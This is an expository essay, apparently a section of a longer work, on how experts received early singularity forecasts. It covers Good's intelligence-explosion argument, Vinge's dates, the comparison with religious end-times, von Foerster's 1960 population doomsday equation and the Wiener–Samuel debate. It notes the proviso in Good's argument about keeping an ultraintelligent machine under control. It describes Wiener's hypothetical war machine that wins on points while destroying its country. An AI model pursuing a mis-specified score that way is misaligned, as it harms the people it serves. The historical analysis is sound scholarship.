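# How experts received early singularity forecasts: the comparison with religious end-times, the reasons for dismissal, and what changed

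## What the singularity forecasts said and what they were compared to

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes so fast or so radical that earlier expectations no longer apply, usually because machines have surpassed human intelligence. A small number of mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and some of them predicted dates. For decades most experts ignored or rejected it. Many of those who rejected it compared it to religious prophecies of the end of the world, and the comparison was later summed up as "the rapture of the nerds". The forecasters made different claims, and whether the comparison was a good reason to disbelieve them depends partly on which claim is being considered.

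### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" comes to us secondhand, from a memorial article that Stanislaw Ulam wrote about his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of electronic computing who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it approaches no limit there. Ulam was summarizing the conversation, not quoting von Neumann. His summary gives no date or mechanism and does not mention thinking machines.

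The closest von Neumann came to this in his own words was a 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can we survive technology*. He described a "rapidly maturing crisis" in which technology had outgrown the geographical and political room available on Earth. Ulam also recorded that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War came true, but his fear that another calamity would follow almost at once did not. Ulam suspected that he took too purely rational a view of history.

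I. J. Good, a British statistician, supplied the mechanism. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, predicted that once people had a good enough machine they could set it to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, ending in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form in which later writers quote it. Taken apart, it runs as follows:

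1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

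Step 3 contains a small inference that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out in *The Singularity*. If humans design the first such machine, it is within the range of what humans can design. A better designer than any human can go beyond that range, and so can design something more intelligent than itself. Writers often leave out the proviso in step 5. Chalmers and the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, both stop quoting just before it, which makes Good sound much more cheerful than he was.

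None of the five steps has a date, but Good separately thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his timing but doesn't affect steps 2 to 4. A reader looking for religious overtones could find them in the opening passage of Good's article, where he first claims that human survival depends on building the machine early and soon afterwards guesses that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image".

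Chalmers says Good's article was largely unappreciated in its day, and he rebuilt its argument so that an opponent would have to say which part fails. His first premise is that there will be artificial intelligence at least equal to human intelligence. The second is that, if so, there will soon be a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that, if there is such a machine, there will soon be one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", which are disasters, a lack of inclination to go on, or deliberate prevention. His timetable is loose, allowing centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. He measures intelligence by behavior alone, so his conclusion doesn't depend on whether a machine could really understand anything or be conscious. He admits that his argument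 is more vulnerable to the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be compared across humans and machines.

Much of the later dispute concerns the last premise. Suppose that each improvement in a machine's ability to design machines leads, on average, to *k* further improvements of similar size. One initial improvement then produces a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is one half, the total comes to 2 and the process dies away. If *k* is above 1, the total grows until physical limits stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI writer who counts himself among Good's followers, states the strong form of the claim in these terms and compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. Good's steps do not settle the value of *k*. They show at most that each machine could design a better one, and the gains could still shrink every time. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt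 University, makes this objection when he argues that defenders of the singularity have not justified their assumptions about growth.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to Good's mechanism and gave it its best-known dates. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, began: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Vinge wrote that the human era would end shortly after that. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, four years of that range remain.

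Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three relied on steady growth in computing power. He also considered how he might be wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. In that case, the computers of the day might have been short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, improvements in hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the singularity would never happen.

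He was much less guarded on other points. He held that if the singularity can happen, it will, because each step brings such a large competitive advantage that a ban would only give that advantage to someone else. He named human extinction as one possibility, and did not think it was necessarily the most frightening one.

### Three claims under one word

Vinge's paper set off a great deal of loose conversation, and in 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, tried to tighten it. He invited 34 people to comment, Good among them, and thirteen did. One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, complained that different authors meant different things by "the singularity", as did the same author on different occasions. He pulled three claims apart:

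- *Verticality*: technological change becomes extremely fast.
- *Superintelligence*: there come to be intellects that greatly exceed the best human minds.
- *Unpredictability*: nobody on this side of the event can know what the world will be like on the other.

A person can accept any of these claims without the others. Bostrom imagined a world with mature nanotechnology, meaning machinery that assembles things molecule by molecule, but no superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast, but human designers would still need years to work out what to build, and he did not expect a singularity from it. He did accept superintelligence, and *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. But he doubted that what followed would be wholly unpredictable. He thought a superintelligence would probably spread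 into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that the world it made would reflect whatever values its builders had given it. He also objected on practical grounds that if people can know nothing about what comes after the singularity, they have no reason to try to steer toward a good outcome.

Vinge softened his position on this point. In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list that hosted the discussion, Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Nine days later, on the same list, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and the progress it brings would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. These claims are much weaker than a wall across the future, and harder to object to. Vinge had never relied much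 on speed alone. He saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches.

Chalmers traces the arithmetic behind the claim about speed to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ …) takes four years. Speed would become infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. The laws of physics rule out infinite speed, though they may allow large increases before the limit. Chalmers stresses that such a speed explosion is logically independent of an intelligence explosion. Vinge had illustrated the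 difference by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed, and doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight.

Yudkowsky goes further and finds that the three main schools of singularity thought tend to contradict each other in their strong versions. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the idea popular, extrapolated smooth curves to date events decades ahead. If the curves hold that well, the school that considers the future unpredictable is wrong. The third school expects an intelligence explosion, which need not follow a smooth curve.

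People often associate the word "singularity" with uploading, which is the transfer of a human mind to a computer, and with living forever. Kurzweil promised both, and wrote that after the singularity "our mortality will be in our own hands". Good's five steps need neither, since they concern machines that design machines. Chalmers discusses whether uploaded people survive as a separate question, after the argument for the explosion. He mentions copying brains earlier, as one way people might build a machine of human intelligence, but this doesn't depend on whether the copy is still the same person. Vinge (1993) brings up immortality only near the end of *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his paper, where he lists it among humanity's "most extravagant hopes" and then expresses doubts about it. He writes that a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after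 a few thousand years, while one that did grow might have little fellow feeling left for the mind it started as. A critic who distrusts the wish to escape death can therefore object to Kurzweil on those grounds, but not to Good.

### Prophecies of the end

*Apocalypticism*, the broadest of the religious terms, is the belief that the present world will soon end and a radically different one will replace it. Cole-Turner adds that such views typically divide the world sharply between good and evil. They were present in Judaism at the beginning of the Common Era, and the founders of Christianity shared them. *Millenarianism* is the expectation of a collective and total transformation of life on earth. The name refers to Christ's thousand-year reign in Christian prophecy, but scholars also apply it to secular movements. The *Rapture*, in some evangelical Christian teaching, is the moment when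 Christ takes believers up from the earth before the end.

Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), written with Carole C. Carlson, arranged these elements in sequence for a very large American readership. In Cole-Turner's summary, the Rapture comes almost without warning and is followed by seven years of Tribulation, at first prosperous and then catastrophic, under a ruler who proves to be the Antichrist. Christ then returns, destroys his enemies and reigns for a thousand years, after which God remakes heaven and earth down to the atoms.

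Lindsey also gave an approximate date. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus says that "this generation" will not pass away until all these things take place. Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948. He counted a generation as about forty years and concluded that everything could happen by about 1988, though he added "if this is a correct deduction" and reminded readers that only God knows the day. The date passed without a Rapture. According to Cole-Turner, when this happens, the specific prediction usually loses credit, but the broader faith survives and believers revise the details. The first Christians had expected the dead to rise within a few decades and had to adjust in the same way. The evangelical pastor Rick Warren, writing a generation after Lindsey, called speculation about the exact timing futile.

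Cole-Turner compares Lindsey with Kurzweil and finds that both expect great changes within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. They disagree about the cause, which is God for Lindsey and technology for Kurzweil.

The comparison fits the earlier forecasters, Good and Vinge, less closely. Both expected their event within about a generation, but Good laid out no sequence of cosmic ages, and Vinge doubted that anyone could say much about what came after, which is nearly the opposite of Lindsey's third point. Vinge's grounds were also different. He relied on a trend in hardware and described what it would look like if the trend stopped, whereas Lindsey argued that scripture had correctly foretold the life of Jesus and so should be trusted about the rest.

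### Description and argument

People who compare the singularity to religious prophecy may be doing either of two things. Some are describing the idea: its shape, its emotional appeal, or its ancestry. Cole-Turner writes in this spirit. He raises the possibility that centuries of religious expectation produced a culture that looks forward to a transformed future, and that technologists inherited the habit. Whether their predictions come true, he says, remains to be seen. David Brin, a science-fiction writer and another of Hanson's thirteen, placed Vinge in a long tradition of "techno-transcendentalism", alongside Marxists, Freudians and enthusiasts for nuclear power, and then declared that he believed a singularity highly likely. (His reason was that the alternative was too awful to accept, which will not have reassured anyone who suspected wishful thinking.)

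Others use the comparison to argue that the forecast is false. Resemblance alone does not show this, so they need a further premise. One possible premise is that prophecies of an imminent transformation of the world have repeatedly failed. If the singularity is another prophecy of the same kind, it will probably fail too. This inference depends on whether Good's argument belongs with Lindsey's reading of Matthew or with ordinary technology forecasts, which have a mixed record. Another possible premise is that people believe in the singularity because they are afraid to die. If so, their belief is poor evidence that it is coming. This is a reason to discount their confidence, but it does not show that any of Good's steps is wrong.

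## The 1960s: a dated doomsday, a warning about machines, and the first rebuttals

In November 1960, a year after Good's lecture at IBM, the journal Science published *Doomsday*, by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960). They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Mora and Amiot were his students. Their forecast did not concern computers, but they called the date a "singularity", in the strict mathematical sense, and experts received it much as they later received forecasts about machines. The forecast period has also ended, so we can check who was right.

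### The doomsday equation

The model starts from the growth rate per person, *a*, which is the birth rate minus the death rate. If *a* stays constant, the population grows exponentially and doubles at fixed intervals. Biologists often assume instead that *a* falls as the population *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food and space. The population then levels off in an S-shaped curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well.

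Von Foerster and his students thought that people might be an exception. People communicate, so they can form coalitions, until in the extreme case the whole species acts as a single player in a game against nature. More people would then mean better protection and better technology, and *a* would rise with *N*:

*a* = *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*)

The population's total growth per year is *a* times *N*, which gives

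d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1+1/*k*)

To solve this, collect the terms in *N* on one side and integrate. The result is *kN*^(−1/*k*) = *a*₀(*t*₀ − *t*), where *t*₀ is a constant that has to come from the data. Solving for *N* gives

*N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*, where *K* = (*k*/*a*₀)^*k*

As the date *t* approaches *t*₀, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and *N* goes to infinity. The paper calls *t*₀ "doomsday". This growth is hyperbolic, so it reaches infinity on a definite date, which exponential growth never does.

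The authors then collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found the best-fitting constants to be *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹, *k* = 0.99 and *t*₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 percent.

Since *k* is so close to 1, the growth rate in percent is roughly 100 divided by the number of years left until doomsday, and the population doubles in about half the time left. (The paper prints 0.445 of the time left, but its own formula gives 0.50.) In 1960, with 66 years to go, the next doubling would take 33 years and the one after that about 16, with infinitely many doublings before the end of 2026. Solomonoff's ever faster computers follow the same arithmetic.

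A curve can reach a singularity without a value of *k* near 1. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant points out that any exponent above zero on the growth rate produces a singularity when projected forward. He estimates an exponent of about 0.55 for the world economy since 10,000 BCE, compared with 1.01 for von Foerster's population curve.

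"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" emphasized how stable its date was. It said Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, while its own forecast extrapolated only 4 percent beyond the last observation. That 4 percent is measured in calendar years since Christ, and over those years the equation took the population from under three billion to infinity.

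The formula also fit the distant past less well than it appeared to. It gives about 95 million people for the year 1, while modern estimates range from about 170 million to 300 million or more. The small deviation of 7 percent therefore depended partly on which estimates the authors had found.

### Letters to Science

The New York Times and Time covered the paper, and Walt Kelly worked it into his comic strip Pogo. Time (1960) began its story by observing that every date prophets of doom had set for humanity to outbreed its food supply had proved wrong. It then distinguished von Foerster from a mystic with a "shattering revelation" because he had come with "earnest and scholarly equations". Within weeks of the first dated forecast, Time had thus raised both the bad record of dated predictions of doom and the difference between a calculation and a vision, which later critics and defenders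 of the singularity would argue over.

Time magazine predicted that food technology would keep ahead of population, at least in advanced countries. Von Foerster and his students agreed, which made their paper unusual among warnings about population. "Our great-great-grandchildren will not starve to death," they wrote. "They will be squeezed to death." They argued that technology had always kept up with population and would probably do so for at least three more generations.

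Mathematicians and demographers were less amused, and Science published letters in which they called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). One letter, *Population Density and Growth* (June 1961), was by Ansley Coale, a demographer at Princeton. It ran to less than two pages, and the three authors' reply ran to about five. The dispute was partly about method. Demographers calculate a future population from fertility and mortality, usually one age group at a time. The three authors deliberately left out that detail and fitted one curve to the total population. They were also engineers and physicists, and many demographers resented the intrusion.

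Demographers objected on biological grounds that the doubling time might become much shorter but could hardly fall below the nine months a baby takes to develop, according to a recent account in Science quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). This is true, and it proves that the curve must fail before doomsday, but it doesn't prove much about when. The formula's doubling time drops below nine months only in the spring of 2025, about a year and a half before the end. A more realistic ceiling is growth of around 4 percent a year, close to the fastest that any large country has managed through births alone. The formula doesn't pass that rate until 2002, so a critic in 1961 could have accepted the curve for another forty years on biological grounds.

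Harold Dorn, a statistician who surveyed world population growth for Science in 1962, thought the forecast would fail much sooner. He saw no need to discuss the paper at length, and wrote that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

The authors replied that April with a letter called *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. In the standard distinction, a projection works out what follows if certain assumptions hold, while a forecast also asserts that they will hold. Demographers usually call their own figures projections, which protects them from criticism when the figures turn out wrong. The authors could claim the same protection, since the line under the doomsday paper's title says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" for two millennia. But they also wrote that they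 could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and that their principle of adequate technology would hold for three more generations "with considerable confidence". Dorn had reason to read those statements as a forecast.

### How far it was a joke

The date was at least partly a joke. Friday the thirteenth is traditionally unlucky, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fit did give 2026.87, which is in mid-November, but an ordinary fit would land on the right hundredth of a year only about once in a hundred tries. Someone may therefore have adjusted it, perhaps when choosing which estimates to discard. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes that the paper never gives the birthday as a reason. The margin of error was five and a half years, so the exact day had no scientific significance.

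"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" contains other jokes. It runs the equation backward and dates Adam, the moment when *N* equals 1, to 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. It also proposes a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and expresses regret that emigrants into space could not be given a permit to re-enter.

For *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers to find out what he had intended. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and an early draft had people "choke" to death before he and his students settled on having them squeezed to death. He wrote all the replies to critics, although they carried three names, and never broke character in them. The journal Science once sent him a letter it planned to publish, and he mistook it for an attack and submitted a withering rebuttal. When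 the journal told him the letter was a joke, he had to rewrite his reply in a hurry.

But von Foerster meant some of it. The paper ends with a sober recommendation that, since nobody wants shorter lives, people should cut the birth rate to about half, or a little over two children per family on average. When a woman in Nova Scotia wrote to him about forced pregnancies and unsafe birth control, he replied that he agreed wholeheartedly and would use what influence he had. He kept the correspondence until he died forty years later. MacEachern leaves open what von Foerster intended. Time concluded in 1960 that he did not believe the population would become infinite and was using the prediction to draw attention to a real problem, and this still seems the best reading. The absurdity of an infinite population shows that the growth rate has to stop rising, and he and his co-authors hoped that people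 would stop the rise deliberately.

Readers often missed the tone. Textbooks in genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation into the 1980s, usually at face value. In 1963 a witness for the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee that feeding the approaching crowds would require pesticides. The equation also appeared in a 1971 abortion case before the US Supreme Court, as evidence that the government had no compelling interest in a larger population. Nearly forty years after the equation was published, the Protestant magazine The Christian Century ran an essay that offered it as the pessimistic scenario for "human eschatology" (eschatology is theological doctrine about last things).

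### What happened to the curve

Dorn's record never came. The table compares the formula's results with United Nations estimates of the actual mid-year population, in billions, and gives the growth rate for each.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Growth rate in the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
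| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5% | 1.0% |

For three decades, the world's population was larger than the supposedly absurd formula predicted. The mathematician James Serrin checked the formula in a 1975 letter to *Science*, *Is "Doomsday" on Target?*, and found that it was on target. In 1987 the management scientist Stuart Umpleby found that the population was ahead of the formula's prediction. His letter, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, appeared in the same journal two months after the population passed five billion, and he lists it with the rest of the debate in *Papers on World Population*. The formula had predicted four billion people in 1980 and five billion in late 1989. According to *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987), the population reached four billion in 1974 and five billion only thirteen years later.

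Umpleby came to see the dispute as a scientific revolution in the historian Thomas Kuhn's sense, between natural scientists who observed instability and demographers who assumed stability. He published that argument in 1990, and within about four years the actual population had dropped below the curve. MacEachern dates the crossing to around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still had the population above the curve in 1994, the halfway point to doomsday. The disagreement is small, since current figures put the population almost on the curve at that point. The gap then widened quickly. The population reached six billion in 1999, more than three years later than the formula predicted, and eight billion in 2022, nineteen years late.

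The growth rates in the table show that the trend broke long before the totals did. Actual growth peaked at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963, above the formula's 1.6 percent, which built up a surplus of people. From the mid-1970s growth was slower than the formula required, but the surplus took almost twenty years to run out. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says of von Foerster in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Serrin and Umpleby compared totals. If they had checked whether growth was still accelerating, as the theory required, they would have had reason to worry about the theory by 1975 and good evidence against it by 1987.

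The critics were right that the curve could not reach its end, and that one has to look at births and deaths to see why. Fertility fell as contraception spread, women got more schooling and paid work, and families moved to cities. The equation includes none of these factors. But the critics were wrong to treat an impossible endpoint as proof that the formula was useless in the meantime. It beat the conventional projections, which repeatedly came out too low in the 1960s and 1970s.

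The world's birth rate has fallen by slightly more than half since 1960, which is about the cut that von Foerster and his students recommended. But no one set up a peoplo-stat, and there is little reason to think that their paper caused the fall.

Science returned to the paper in October 2026 with an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall of the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), Birchenall finds no fault with the mathematics but argues that the forecast wrongly treated the conditions of one period as permanent. He imagines an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolates population growth from the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, and so expects today's population by the year 1000. This answers the boast about Charlemagne and Napoleon well, because it shows that the doomsday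 date looks stable only to observers who come late enough. Birchenall ends by extending Japan's current rate of population loss to the whole planet, which would leave it empty of people on Tuesday, 5 May 3108.

The predicted Friday came three weeks ago, with about 8.3 billion people alive. Researchers marked it with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, described in Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). Many of them laughed at the old prediction and then discussed superintelligent computers. Birchenall had already connected the prediction with AI. According to the Italian newspaper Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*, he asks for the same caution about AI forecasts, because present progress may be real and important without putting the world on an inevitable path to ever faster growth. This is a fair warning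 about extrapolating curves, and it applies to Kurzweil. It has less force against Good, who had no curve to extrapolate. But Good's forecast may share a weak point with von Foerster's, since both rely on feedback. Von Foerster's loop from people to technology to more people broke when richer people chose to have fewer children, and a loop from machines to better machines could also break at some step.

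### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

Six months before the doomsday paper, Science published a warning about machines by Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who had founded cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the comfortable belief that a machine can do only what its makers have put into it, and that people therefore remain in control. His best example was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, which improved by playing and could beat Samuel.

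Wiener argued that a machine pursues the goal people gave it, which may differ from the goal they had in mind. He imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from practice games. If the scoring in those games doesn't match what the country really wants, the machine may win on points at the expense of everything people care about, including the country's survival. He also argued that even if people can eventually understand any machine, it can finish its task before they understand it, so their criticism comes too late. Wiener concluded that if people start a process they cannot interrupt, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

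He drew on the tales of the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the bottle, and on W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. He gave no date and did not predict an intelligence explosion.

Samuel answered in September, also in Science, with a short article that had Wiener's title and the words "A Refutation". A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, and has no will, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He added that people who actually worked on computing had held this reassuring view since Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines. His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

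1. A machine does only what its instructions tell it to do.
2. Any intention that it seems to have is therefore the programmer's intention, or a subsidiary one that it derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down.
3. A program may revise those rules, or revise the way it revises them. One machine may even design a second, more capable machine. But it can do none of this until someone has told it how to proceed.
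4. However far the process goes, there remains a complete gap between carrying out human wishes and having a will of its own.

Samuel thought that anyone who denied step 4 must either believe in magic or believe that human beings are as mechanical as their machines, and he refused to believe the second.

In step 3, Samuel surprisingly accepted much of what Good would argue five years later. He agreed that machines could design better machines, but denied that this would ever give them purposes of their own.

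Samuel's claim is true if "put in" means that a program's behavior follows from its instructions and inputs, but false if it means that the programmer foresaw the behavior. Only the second meaning would reassure anyone who worries about control, and Samuel's own work is a counterexample to it. He had reported in 1959 that his checkers program could learn, in eight to ten hours of machine time, to play a better game than the person who wrote it. He had supplied the rules of checkers, a list of features that might matter in a position and a method for adjusting their weights, but he had not supplied the moves that beat him, and could not have.

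Even if all four steps of Samuel's argument hold, Wiener's war machine still wins on points and destroys the country. It has no will, every instruction in it came from a person, and the fatal plan is exactly what Samuel called a subsidiary intention, derived by the rules from a goal that someone wrote down carelessly. Wiener mainly feared this kind of obedience, and Samuel had shown only that the machine would not rebel. To answer Wiener, Samuel would have needed to argue that people can always inspect the derived intentions before the machine acts on them, and Wiener's point about speed was a reason to doubt that.

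Wiener was partly to blame for the misunderstanding. He had also compared machines to slaves and remarked that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. That passage suggests a machine with wishes of its own, and Samuel's objection applies directly to it. Wiener's genie was also an unlucky choice, because he used it to illustrate wishes granted too literally, but it allowed Samuel to treat the whole article as a belief in magic. Physicists and engineers would later treat the singularity as a belief in the Rapture. In both cases, critics attacked an image and paid little attention to the argument it stood for.

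Near the end of his refutation, Samuel allowed for a possible exception. Some researchers hoped to build networks of artificial neurons, connected at random and trained with reward and punishment, as people train young animals. Nobody would know the internal connections of such a network, and its behavior would be unpredictable and therefore potentially dangerous. Samuel saw no threat yet, because the largest networks in 1960 were closer to a flatworm than to a human brain. But if practical machines of this type appeared, he wrote, people would have to look much harder at the implications than he or Wiener had. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks trained partly with reward, so by Samuel's own account his refutation does not cover them.

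Wiener returned to the subject in his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), which discusses machines that learn and machines that reproduce. Its subtitle describes it as a comment on points where cybernetics "impinges on religion". The book won a National Book Award in 1965, after his death. Religious language was therefore part of this discussion from early on, and Wiener used it himself while warning about machines.

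### The silence around Good

Samuel thought Wiener deserved a refutation, but Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion apparently received none. Later writers on the subject mention no detailed reply from any prominent computer scientist of the 1960s.

The paper's publication in *Advances in Computers*, a series of survey volumes, may explain some of this. Only a few of its nearly sixty pages concern the explosion. Most of the rest set out a speculative theory of how groups of neurons store meaning, with proposals for information retrieval. A reader who came for the survey could easily take the opening pages as a rhetorical flourish. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the war, was also outside the small group that led AI research, and he had no program to show.

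The field's leaders did not find the idea outlandish. Marvin Minsky, who ran AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in Scientific American in 1966 that once programs had a genuine capacity to improve themselves, a rapid evolutionary process would begin. He could not say how near that threshold was, but he thought the world would not be the same after it. Minsky wrote this in passing, at the end of an article about programs that solved algebra problems and recognized analogies. Neither he nor his colleagues made it a research question; they were occupied with building the machines, which they expected to do soon.

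Filmmakers paid more attention. Stanley Kubrick consulted both Good and Minsky for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a ship's computer kills most of its crew. In the years after the paper appeared, a version of Good's concern probably reached far more people through films than through *Advances in Computers*, which cannot have helped scientists take it seriously.

### Alchemy and the Lighthill report

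Meanwhile, AI researchers were losing credibility over more modest predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first programs that proved theorems, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon went further, predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. None of these predictions came true on time. A computer first beat a reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, twenty-nine years after the deadline.

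The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus noticed the pattern early. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, hired him to look at the field, which led to his 1965 report, usually called *Alchemy and AI*. He reviewed work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and in each area he found quick success on easy cases, followed by a slowdown that the researchers had not expected. They took the early success as a first step toward human intelligence, but Dreyfus remarked that by that standard the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress toward the moon.

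Dreyfus argued that people do not solve problems by following rules step by step. A chess player sees that one part of the board matters before working through any moves, and a listener picks the right meaning of an ambiguous sentence without considering all the wrong ones. He doubted that a digital computer could do either. He therefore compared AI researchers to alchemists, who kept getting interesting results from their furnaces and went on believing that they were close to making gold.

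Dreyfus's comparison with alchemy, like the end-of-time comparison, likens a research program to a discredited belief. Dreyfus supported his better, because he described the shared pattern and documented it case by case. He was right that the pattern gave reason to distrust AI researchers' timetables, but it did not support the stronger claim that their goal was unreachable. Alchemists failed because chemical methods cannot turn lead into gold, and Dreyfus had no comparable result about computers. He had also emphasized how badly chess programs played, but in 1967 he lost to one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the AI researchers he had annoyed long enjoyed his defeat.

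Governments reached similar conclusions about the timetables. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and public funding for it largely ended. In Britain the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no stake in AI, to assess the field. *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (Lighthill, 1973) divided it into three categories. Lighthill approved of advanced automation, such as machines that read print or guide missiles, and of computer models of the brain and nervous system. He thought the third category, general-purpose robots and programs meant to connect the other two, had failed to have the impact its advocates promised.

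He gave a technical reason, the combinatorial explosion. When a program searches through possible moves or proofs, the number of options multiplies with every step ahead. Methods that worked in a toy world of a few blocks on a table therefore failed on problems of realistic size, and the programs did well only where people had supplied detailed knowledge of the task.

Lighthill also reported that able and respected scientists had written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised readers to compare such predictions with what the field had promised and delivered over the previous twenty-five years. This was sound advice about dates, and the dates in those letters did turn out to be wrong. But the comparison was much weaker evidence about whether machines would ever exceed human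 intelligence, because the obstacle he identified was a defect of particular search methods running on very small computers.

The Science Research Council cut its support for AI back to a few universities. British researchers learned that large promises could cost them their funding, and those in the United States, where military sponsors were also asking for practical results, learned much the same. Many became cautious about the subject Good and Minsky had raised, and some avoided the term "artificial intelligence". Scientists in other fields remembered the missed deadlines. Simon's twenty years had ended in 1985, eight years before Vinge gave his talk.

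## 1988 to 2005: how the comparison with the Rapture took hold

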